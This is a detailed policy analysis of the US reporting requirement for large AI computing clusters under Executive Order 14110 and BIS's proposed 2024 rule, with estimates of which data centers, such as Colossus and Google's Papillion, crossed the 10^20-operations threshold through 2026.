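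The proposed rule would have covered both cases if links faster than 300 Gbit/s connected the buildings. Oracle's 2025 design uses 400 and 800 Gbit/s equipment, so Zettascale10 would very probably have counted as one cluster. BIS had changed the definition in a way that fit this kind of site a year before Oracle announced Zettascale10, whether or not it intended to.

Without the location condition, however, the proposed definition could also cover distant data centers that cloud companies connect for ordinary purposes, such as copying customers' files. Suppose a single 400 Gbit/s cable joins two data centers with 50,000 chips each. Read literally, the definition makes them one cluster of 100,000 chips, although the cable provides only 8 Mbit/s for each chip at one end, which is slower than many home internet connections. On the same reading, a cloud company's whole network of data centers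 could count as one cluster with no single location to report.

BIS may have meant to prevent this by keeping the phrase "data center networking", which usually refers to the network inside a data center and might exclude a long-distance cable. But that reading would also make it less certain that links between buildings count. BIS's summary of the definition doesn't settle the question, because it shortens the phrase to "networking".

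Researchers have also been developing ways to train a single model across distant sites with far less communication between them. A company with two distant sites that exceed 10^20 operations per second only together could then train one model on both over a 200 Gbit/s line. The order would have excluded the sites because they were in different places, and the proposed rule would have excluded them because the line was too slow.

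## What the government collected before the order was revoked

BIS carried out one mandatory survey under the order, in which some companies reported computing clusters. Their answers are confidential. BIS also proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order.

### The January 2024 survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS later wrote in the Federal Register that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". It called the survey a pilot in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

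The order's requirement to report clusters also applied to owners who trained no models. Some of the largest owners, such as Google and Meta, would have received the survey anyway because they also train large models. A company that built clusters only to rent them out would not have fit BIS's description of the survey's recipients.

There is little evidence on whether BIS surveyed such owners. On 29 January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* described new reporting duties for developers of the most powerful AI systems and added that "they must likewise report large computing clusters able to train these systems". Months later, the law firm Mayer Brown concluded that this statement probably referred to the survey. Because "they" refers to the developers, the statement doesn't show that anyone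 else had to answer the survey.

The best evidence that BIS went further comes from another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, whose *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". That could mean BIS surveyed cloud companies as cluster owners. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon were both developers and compute providers, and BIS could have chosen them for their work on models.

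A trade association's comment on the proposed rule gives some idea of the survey questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked BIS to refine its questions about performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities and the role of outside evaluators, and to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development. These topics all concern models, but SIIA was suggesting improvements and had no reason to list every question.

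### What officials said about the answers

Nine months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that developers had told the Commerce Department about their safety test results, their training plans and the "large computing clusters they possess capable of such training". The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) contains the same sentence, so the two documents are really one piece of evidence.

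This is good evidence that the government received some reports of clusters. It doesn't show how many companies or clusters there were, where the clusters were, how fast they could compute, or whether any of them reached the cluster threshold. A smaller cluster could also train a 10^26-operation model, only more slowly, so a company could fairly have called it "capable of such training".

The word "possess" also matters for developers that rent computing clusters. If such a developer reported only the machines it owned, the government would have needed a separate report from the cloud company to learn about the rented cluster.

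Section 705 of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing the answers unless the President decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Outsiders therefore can't compare the answers with satellite images or company announcements, or find out whether any owner failed to report.

In January 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, sued the Commerce Department and its standards agency under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the order. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), the foundation wanted to know why the administration had invoked emergency powers to regulate AI. The lawsuit was unlikely to produce the survey answers because the foundation had begun its requests on 14 November 2023, more than ten weeks before BIS issued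 the survey.

### Quarterly notices under the proposed rule

The proposed rule would have replaced this single survey with quarterly notices. Companies would have emailed them to BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, with each notice covering the next six months. A company planning to open a cluster in September, for example, would have had to include it in its April notice, about five months ahead.

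BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete. It would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, although it could have asked for more time.

A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations, it could have stopped until it had new plans. BIS would therefore have received explicit answers for almost two years from a company that had left the field, and would not have had to guess whether a company that filed nothing had nothing to report.

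BIS estimated that the survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. If there were 15, each would need an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks of full-time work for one person. BIS didn't separately estimate the time needed to report on clusters.

The rule would have applied to US companies and their foreign branches. The law firm Steptoe noticed that BIS had not mentioned subsidiaries and inferred that the rule did not cover them. If so, a US company could have avoided reporting an overseas cluster by putting it under a foreign subsidiary.

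Steptoe also pointed out that BIS could not have used the rule to make a company improve its security, for instance. Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* questioned whether a maximum fine of $10,000 would be enough to make companies comply. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford a cluster at the threshold, but its executives might take the possible year in prison more seriously.

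### The missing questions about clusters

In the background section of its proposal, BIS repeated the order's requirement to report a cluster's location and total computing power, but the text of the proposed regulation didn't require either.

BIS listed four topics that its questions had to address:

- the company's training activities and how it protected them
- who held the model's weights and how they protected them
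- the results of red-team tests
- other information on the safety of models or on risks to national security

The first three are about models, and the fourth is too general to guarantee a question about a cluster. On a literal reading, a company that owned a cluster but no models would have had to answer questions about weights and tests that didn't exist.

The quarterly notice might not have supplied the missing information. A company had to identify its planned activities, but Steptoe thought the notice could be fairly general. It might have been enough to write that the company was building a cluster above the threshold.

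BIS could still have asked where the cluster was and how fast it could compute, because its questions were not limited to the four topics. Legal researcher Bullock (2024) considered this power extremely broad and flexible in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. The omission would have let officials choose whether to collect details that the order required, though it would have made no difference if BIS had asked every owner for them.

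The regulation was also unclear about existing clusters. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, while the proposed text covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company whose cluster had been running for a year was doing none of these. But BIS wrote in its background explanation that companies that "have developed" large clusters would also have to report, and keep reporting for as long as they met the requirements.

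### What commenters wanted BIS to change

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed that the owner of an existing cluster report it in detail once and afterwards simply confirm that it was still running. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked BIS to clarify the same point. BIS had already promised in its background explanation that a company with no changes could send "a simple notification", but had not written this clearly into the regulation.

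All three groups also thought quarterly reports were too frequent and that BIS had underestimated the work involved. The Chamber said companies would need to involve lawyers as well as the teams that manage hardware, test models and forecast customer demand for computing power. It asked for annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months.

The difference matters because each notice covered only the next six months. Reports every six months would have covered the whole year, but with annual reports, a company could have planned and opened a cluster during the other half of the year without advance notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, supported the quarterly schedule and considered anything less frequent than every six months insufficient.

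MIRI also proposed the most direct remedy for the missing cluster questions, a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. It wanted owners to list their chips, describe the connections between them, and report power use and planned expansions. BIS could then have calculated a cluster's speed itself, whichever number format the owner had used.

Some of MIRI's other requests went well beyond the order. It asked how much of each cluster's time went to training and who the large customers were, including those below the reporting threshold, who might be trying to avoid it. It also asked how operators would shut down a cluster in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours because there was no universal switch.

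The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), focused more on checking what owners reported. It recommended that chip makers report large sales and that owners report hardware they resell, so that BIS could compare purchases with its register of clusters. In the longer term, the institute wanted chips to provide evidence of their location. The sales reports would have helped BIS find owners who did not report, which neither the survey nor the proposed notices could do.

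More detailed reports would also have done more damage if they leaked. SIIA objected to emailing sensitive information, even as an encrypted attachment, because an intruder in the inbox might find both the file and the password. It suggested a secure government portal and wanted BIS to collect only what national defense required. Location and total computing power would easily meet that standard because the order asked for them, but MIRI's longer list would be harder to justify.

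CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS for a consistent way to measure computing power. They recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but these were for measuring the total computing power used to train a model. A cluster owner could not have used them to decide which of a chip's peak speeds to report.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed using computing power to decide who must report. It argued that BIS should look at performance instead, because a model trained with less computing power could be more dangerous than a larger one. This is a reasonable criticism of the model threshold, but it doesn't apply well to clusters, which have no capabilities to test until someone trains a model on them. The cluster report was meant to find the hardware before that happened.

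### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

BIS justified the reports as a way to prepare the defense industry. It wrote in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable. Dual-use foundation models could improve this equipment further, and other countries were working on the same thing. The government therefore needed to know whether American companies were developing enough suitable models or whether it should encourage them to develop more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether attackers could disable them, and what an enemy could do with them.

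Critics objected to using the Defense Production Act to require these reports. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had intended the Act for wartime supplies of munitions, and that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that modern defense depended on AI, data centers, satellites and drones as well as "tanks and missiles". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) argues that the Act exists to increase production when essential defense goods are scarce. The foundation said that AI was not scarce and that the reports would not increase production.

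The Americans for Prosperity Foundation later called for BIS to withdraw the proposed rule. In an October 2024 statement, it added that the requirements could stifle innovation and threaten companies' confidential business information (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024).

Bullock thought the legal objection was weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency or a shortage. The Act also defines "national defense" broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

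Bullock acknowledged that the proposed reports were unusual because they would continue indefinitely. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994. But he found nothing in the Act that ruled out continuous reporting.

Bullock's argument is particularly strong for clusters. The government can't know whether computing power is scarce without finding out how much there is, so the lack of a known shortage is a poor reason not to ask. A count of clusters is also much more like a traditional industrial survey than a collection of red-team results is. BIS usually asks companies about things like production, technology and investment, and clusters are the equipment companies use to produce models. Yet BIS argued almost entirely about models and mentioned hardware only briefly.

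The political objection is harder to dismiss. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in businesses. The foundation believed that only Congress could authorize the new reports. Bullock disagreed, but thought that Congress should ideally authorize them explicitly. The next President would have found it much harder to remove a reporting duty set by statute.

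Bullock didn't expect the dispute to reach court, because a company subject to the rule would probably have to bring the case. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports every six months and more time to answer questions, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

### The revocation and the legal position in 2026

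At the end of October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to put an amended version of the rule into effect soon, unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Some later papers wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump signed three days later. That order refers to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

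The revocation ended the order's requirement to report clusters and its instruction to the Commerce Department to collect the reports. Because BIS had not finalized the proposed rule, the quarterly notices never became mandatory. The government kept the answers to a survey from early 2024 and anything companies had added since. The confidentiality rules in section 705 still applied to this information.

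Revoking the order left the Defense Production Act unchanged. BIS had cited three sources of authority for its proposed rule: the Act, a 2012 executive order that delegated the President's powers under it, and Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked only the last of these. As long as section 705 of the Act remains in force, a President could order another survey of cluster owners without reinstating the 2023 order.

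By 2026, the government was working on voluntary disclosure instead. On 7 August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sent BIS its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which asked for the full text of a voluntary framework for disclosing and reviewing advanced AI before release. An administration official had said the framework was complete by 1 August. It appears to cover models rather than hardware, and because it is voluntary, it would not require anyone to report a cluster. Neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 proposal requires such a report in late 2026, but it is uncertain whether any other federal rule does.

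## Which data centers reached the threshold

The answers to BIS's survey are confidential, but outsiders can estimate a site's computing speed from satellite images, permits and company statements. By these estimates, no cluster had reached the cluster threshold when President Biden signed the order in October 2023, except perhaps under the most generous way of counting. By the time President Trump revoked it in January 2025, at least seven US sites had a dense 8-bit peak above 10^20 operations per second. Four of the seven fell short in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and the other three were too close to the threshold for anyone outside the companies to be sure whether they reached it.

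Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Its database covered 99 data centers in 2026.

### How Epoch AI estimates computing power

AI data centers give off so much heat that most of them need large cooling units outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate the number of chips from these images. They count the cooling units and fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives them a rough figure for the power the site's computers can draw. They then divide that figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment.

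Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip. If the company hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips it had been buying about three months earlier. Permits help with other details, such as power demand. An air-quality permit, for example, usually lists the backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand.

The researchers estimated that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, had a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But they expect only 80% of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a wrong guess about the chips would add to the error.

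Epoch AI reports each site's capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak performance. It divides the site's dense 8-bit peak by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the peak for one H100. A site therefore reaches 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic at about 50,500 H100 equivalents.

An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so a site needs about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second at that precision. A site with other chips that run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit also needs about 101,000 H100 equivalents. Some chips, such as Google's TPU v4, run both at the same speed, so a site with many of them can reach 10^20 in 16-bit arithmetic with fewer than 101,000 H100 equivalents.

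### The largest clusters in October 2023

The best-documented large machine at the time was Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, its 37,632 AMD chips had a 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, a seventh of the threshold. When Frontier opened in May 2022, it was 92% as fast as the Microsoft cluster associated with OpenAI's GPT-4, with each machine measured in its fastest number format. That implies the Microsoft cluster peaked at about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second in its fastest format, and no higher in 16-bit arithmetic.

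Some companies probably had larger sites by October 2023. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's database, lists a site in Hillsboro, Oregon, that probably belongs to Meta. The site's first building appeared to be operating in August 2023, with an estimated 31,000 H100s. The chips' combined dense 16-bit peak would be 3.1 × 10^19 operations per second, or 31% of the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* (2026) describes another candidate, a Google site near Omaha that had about 21,000 H100 equivalents from January 2023. That is 4.2 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so its 16-bit peak was at most 42% of the threshold.

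These two estimates are weaker than the one for Frontier. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that the buildings were in use because one had no construction equipment around it and vapor was rising from the other's cooling towers. Neither observation shows how many AI chips were inside.

Hillsboro could have exceeded the threshold only on the most generous count, 8-bit with sparsity, which would give 1.2 × 10^20.

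Epoch AI's data could omit a larger cluster, because it mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later. But that cluster would have needed more than twice the peak performance of any known site to reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. The drafters had therefore set the threshold above every publicly known site, though not by a large margin.

### Seven sites by January 2025

The table lists the US sites that Epoch AI estimates reached 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic while the order was in force. Each date is the earliest on which Epoch AI lists the site at that capacity. The last two columns give dense peak performance in multiples of 10^20.

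| Site | Owner | Date | H100 equivalents | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion | Google | 3 August 2024 | 101,000 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| Colossus 1 | xAI | 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| New Albany | Google | 13 September 2024 | 54,000 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| STACK NVA02 | Not listed | 1 October 2024 | 61,000 | 1.21 | 0.60 |
| Hillsboro 2 | Probably Meta | 8 November 2024 | 124,000 | 2.45 | 1.23 |
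| Omaha | Google | 19 November 2024 | 88,000 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Goodyear | Microsoft | 16 January 2025 | 58,000 | 1.15 | 0.57 |

New Albany, STACK NVA02, Omaha and Goodyear qualify only if 8-bit arithmetic counts. Goodyear did so just four days before Trump revoked the order.

For every site except Papillion, the 16-bit column shows half the 8-bit peak, on the assumption that chips are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Epoch AI estimates that Papillion has about 115,000 TPU v4 chips alongside 332,000 newer ones. The TPU v4 is as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so the site's 16-bit peak is more than half its 8-bit peak.

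Epoch AI's estimates can change substantially. In June 2026, it estimated that Papillion had 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, which would have made Colossus 1 the first site to reach 100,000. By October, it had raised that estimate to 101,000. It also raised its estimate for Omaha in late 2024 from 65,000 to 88,000, the figure in its *Google Omaha* (2026).

If Epoch AI had overestimated every site by a factor of 1.4, Papillion, Colossus 1, Hillsboro and Omaha would still exceed 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but the other three sites would not. No site would remain above the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate for Colossus 1 is probably more reliable than the others because it draws on the company's own statements about its chips. Those chips were about 1% short of the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

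It is also uncertain which site reached the threshold first. Epoch AI's record for Hillsboro has no entries between August 2023, when one building was operating, and November 2024, when all four were. Cooling equipment on two of the other three buildings was already nearly complete in August 2023, so Meta could have reached the threshold there months before Google or xAI did.

### Sites that may not have been single clusters

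Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and their hardware has the same owner or operator. It notes that the buildings "may or may not be networked together". The order's definition was stricter about both location and networking.

Most of the strongest candidates would not have qualified if "datacenter" in the order meant a single building. Papillion's capacity was spread over three buildings, Hillsboro's over four and Omaha's over two. The largest of these buildings had about 48,000 H100 equivalents, too few to reach 10^20 even in 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 1 would still have qualified in 8-bit arithmetic, because xAI put it in one former Electrolux factory.

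Hillsboro may not have been a single cluster. Each building had room for about 31,000 H100s, and Meta's published design for training Llama 3 used 24,576. Meta could have filled the site with separate clusters of roughly that size, and it would not have had to report any of them.

The proposed rule had no location condition, so several Google sites could have counted as one cluster if Google had connected them at more than 300 Gbit/s. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's sites around Omaha, including Council Bluffs in Iowa, as a cluster with several campuses. In November 2024, Papillion, Omaha and the eastern Council Bluffs site together had about 227,000 H100 equivalents, with a combined 8-bit peak of 4.5 × 10^20 operations per second.

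Satellite images can't show whether a site trains models or mainly runs them for users. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Papillion but calls this speculative, and it names neither an owner nor a user for STACK NVA02. If the phrase "for training AI" referred to actual use, some of the seven sites might not have qualified.

Epoch AI also had a database of individual computing clusters, which it has since retired. Its researchers recorded whether each entry was a single system with a fast network on one campus, which is much closer to the order's definition. But they estimated they had found only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025.

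*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) used this data and explained why its coverage varied by company. The data included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It also had little information on Google's TPUs, because Google says very little about where it uses them. This helps explain why Papillion is missing from the paper's account of the largest systems, in which Colossus ranks first as of March 2025.

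The US clusters that Pilz and colleagues found had a combined 16-bit peak of 9.1 × 10^20 operations per second in March 2025. If they had found 10–20% of US capacity too, the true total was between 4.6 × 10^21 and 9.1 × 10^21, enough for roughly 45 to 90 clusters at the threshold. The actual number of such clusters must have been much lower, since owners also had many smaller ones, but there was plenty of hardware for clusters that outsiders had not identified.

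Epoch AI's newer database covers more, an estimated 46% of world capacity in December 2026. It is still particularly weak on Amazon, whose standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon's absence from the table is therefore poor evidence that it had no cluster above the threshold.

### BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies

In the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It also wrote that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so most companies in the count would have been included because of their clusters.

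Epoch AI's dates are consistent with this range. On the day BIS published its estimate, Google and xAI each had a site above 10^20 in 8-bit arithmetic, and Meta may have had one. The number of companies over the threshold could also have been zero, because in 16-bit arithmetic xAI's Colossus 1 was just short, and Google and Meta would have had nothing to report if each building counted separately.

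The highest figure, 15 companies, looks too high. Over the next six months, which a company's first notice would have covered, the table adds only Microsoft and whoever owned the chips at STACK NVA02. With Google, xAI and Meta, that makes about five companies. The table may be missing Amazon and a few others, but a count of 15 would probably have to include companies that had only plans.

The range is strangely wide, given that BIS had sent companies a mandatory survey eight months earlier. BIS may not have needed a more precise number. The estimate appears in a section on whether the rule would burden small businesses, and the answer was no whether the rule covered two companies or 15.

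BIS expected the number to rise as AI developed, but noted that the Secretary of Commerce could limit the increase by updating the technical conditions.

### Colossus 1 and Grok 3

Colossus 1 is the most useful case because its owner, xAI, also trained a model there that exceeded the threshold for models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction in Memphis to 24 April 2024. The site had 25,000 H100s on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September, 131 days after work began. Cleanview, which also tracks data centers, agrees that xAI powered up the site in September.

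The cluster met the order's other conditions. xAI's *Our gigafactory* describes a "single interconnected cluster" with network bandwidth of 2.8 Tbit/s per server. If each server has eight chips, that is 350 Gbit/s per chip, which is fast enough to meet the networking requirements of both the order and the proposed rule.

When Colossus crossed the threshold depends on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, it crossed between 11 August and 2 September 2024. In 16-bit arithmetic, it needed about 1,100 more chips, and the date is much less certain. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, which would mean early December if it started counting on 2 September. Epoch AI lists the larger cluster only from 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. xAI could have added the 1,100 chips at any time between 2 September and 17 February.

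xAI used Colossus to train Grok 3, a language model that it released in February 2025. Elon Musk stated that pre-training used 100,000 H100s and ten times as much computing power as Grok 2, as Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 and 3.0 × 10^25 for Grok 2, a ratio of about 15. If Musk's ratio was exact and the estimate for Grok 2 is right, Grok 3 took 3.0 × 10^26.

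Either total is at least three times the model threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision", but in later work on Grok 4 it warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. Even an error of a half would not bring Grok 3 below the model threshold.

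xAI doesn't appear to have published the date on which training began. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 134 days to perform 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 67 days in 8-bit. Both fit between September 2024 and the release. If xAI started as soon as all 100,000 chips were ready, the run could have passed 10^26 operations around 1 October in 16-bit arithmetic, or two weeks earlier in 8-bit.

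The first known model above the model threshold may therefore have been trained on a cluster slightly below the cluster threshold in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

BIS's survey probably came too early to give warning of xAI's cluster, since BIS issued it 89 days before construction started. It is not public whether xAI received the survey or whether BIS asked companies to update their answers.

The proposed rule would have worked better if it had already been in force. If xAI had settled its plans in time for the notice due on 15 April, BIS would have known about them 140 days before the 100,000 chips were ready. Otherwise, the notice due on 15 July would still have arrived 49 days before the chips were ready and about 11 weeks before a 16-bit training run could have passed 10^26 operations. xAI could have taken 30 of those days to answer BIS's questions.

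This assumes that xAI counted 8-bit operations. If it counted 16-bit operations, it would have had to report only its planned expansion. If it had not decided to expand by July, its first cluster notice would have been due on 15 October, possibly two weeks after the model passed the reporting threshold for models.

A cluster report would have added little if xAI had also reported its plans for Grok 3. It would have mattered more if xAI had been building the cluster for somebody else to use. That kind of arrangement came later, in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's capacity while Musk's company still owned the chips.

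## How faster chips and larger sites changed what the threshold picks out

A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second still needs about a month to perform 10^26 operations, because both thresholds are fixed. Better hardware did change how many sites exceed the cluster threshold, what it costs to build one, and how a site at the threshold compares with the largest. Epoch AI estimates that two known sites exceeded the threshold in dense 16-bit arithmetic at the end of 2024. By November 2026, at least 28 did, and the largest was at about 15 times the threshold.

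### How fast the largest systems grew

Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, rankings and web searches to collect data on about 500 AI supercomputers, their term for large AI computing clusters on one campus. They kept 389 that they were confident had started operating between January 2019 and the end of February 2025. They fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they opened.

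The peak performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Adding chips and using faster ones each contributed a factor of about 1.6 a year. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.38 a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues think the difference arose because the leading systems mostly used the best chips available.

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated a faster growth rate, with the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. The estimate uses only about ten data points, each with some error. When the researchers varied the data at random to reflect those errors, most of the annual growth factors fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

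Since 2.5 is within that range, the two findings don't prove that growth sped up. They are also hard to compare directly, because Pilz and colleagues tracked the top ten systems in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI tracked the single largest site in 8-bit arithmetic, whether or not its buildings formed one cluster. Later data fit the faster trend, though. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, and its successor, Colossus 2, had 1.475 million in late November 2026, which is again growth by a factor of 3.3 a year.

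Larger sites contributed more to this growth than better chips did. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* separately reported in September 2026 that the record for a site's power capacity had doubled every ten months. That is a factor of 2.3 a year, which leaves a factor of 1.4 for chips that do more work per watt. Even if chips had stopped becoming more efficient in 2024, the largest site's computing capacity would have more than doubled every year.

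If the largest site's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a threshold that initially equals that capacity will be 30% of it after one year and 9% after two. Pilz and colleagues extended their slower trend to June 2030 and projected a leading system with 2 × 10^22 operations per second, 200 times the threshold. At 40% utilization, that system would perform 10^26 operations in three and a half hours. They doubted that anyone could easily supply the nine gigawatts it would need in one place, and expected companies to spread training over several sites instead.

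### How many sites exceed the threshold

Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis gives each site's estimated capacity by date, which allows a count of the sites above 10^20 at different times. The table corrects that list with later estimates, some from Globaia's republished copy of the database. The corrections raise the estimate for Google's Papillion site, lower the estimates for two others, and add three sites missing from the June list: one in Hillsboro that probably belongs to Meta, one in Norway and one in New Jersey.

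| Date | US sites, 16-bit | Sites abroad, 16-bit | US sites, 8-bit | Sites abroad, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 13 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| 11 June 2026 | 24 | 1 | 33 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 27 or more | 1 or more | 35 or more | 5 or more |

The November figures are minimums because they add only a few sites to the June count, including two Meta sites, in Aiken and Los Lunas. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* describes the recent growth of both. All the counts leave out sites that Epoch AI has not found.

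Errors in individual estimates matter less for the later dates than for January 2025, when the leading sites were all close to the threshold. If every June 2026 estimate were too high by a factor of 1.5, 17 of the 24 US sites would still exceed 10^20 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Those 24 sites belonged to only seven companies. Google had eight, Meta probably five, Microsoft four, Amazon three and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) two, while Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, had one each. Seven is well within BIS's 2024 estimate of up to 15 companies. As hardware grew, the Commerce Department would have had many more clusters to record, but most of the reports would have come from companies it already knew.

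The only foreign site above the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic is DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor. It grew from about 34,000 H100 equivalents to 280,000 in January 2026, nearly three times the threshold. Epoch AI's June list does not identify the chips' owner or user. BIS's proposed rule would have covered the site only if the owner was a US company or its foreign branch.

China's sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If its chips are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, the site reaches only 0.8 × 10^20 by that measure, a fifth below the threshold. A US reporting rule would not have applied to Huawei anyway. The site draws 170 megawatts, about four times as much as the Norwegian site, for only 60% more computing power, which shows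 how much the quality of the chips matters.

Estimates for China are also less certain. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI put another Huawei site, in Wuhu, at 97,000 H100 equivalents. Five days later it lowered the figure to 53,000 because it had revised its view of which chips were there. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Analysts can estimate a site's electricity use fairly well from its cooling equipment, but they can't tell from that equipment how fast the site computes.

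### Colossus 2

The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.475 million H100 equivalents. That is a peak of 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (29 times the threshold) and about 1.5 × 10^21 in 16-bit (15 times). At 40% utilization, the whole site could perform 10^26 16-bit operations in two days, or as many 8-bit operations in one.

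SpaceXAI built the site in stages. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares satellite images with the company's filing to go public, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors. Epoch AI believes this cluster was running by October 2025, less than eight months after work on the land began. Its 16-bit peak was about 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second, almost three times the threshold. It could have performed 10^26 operations in 10 or 11 days.

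The filing then describes a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. It is unclear whether the company can run all of these as one machine. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The two-day figure is therefore a best case that all three users may be unable to reach.

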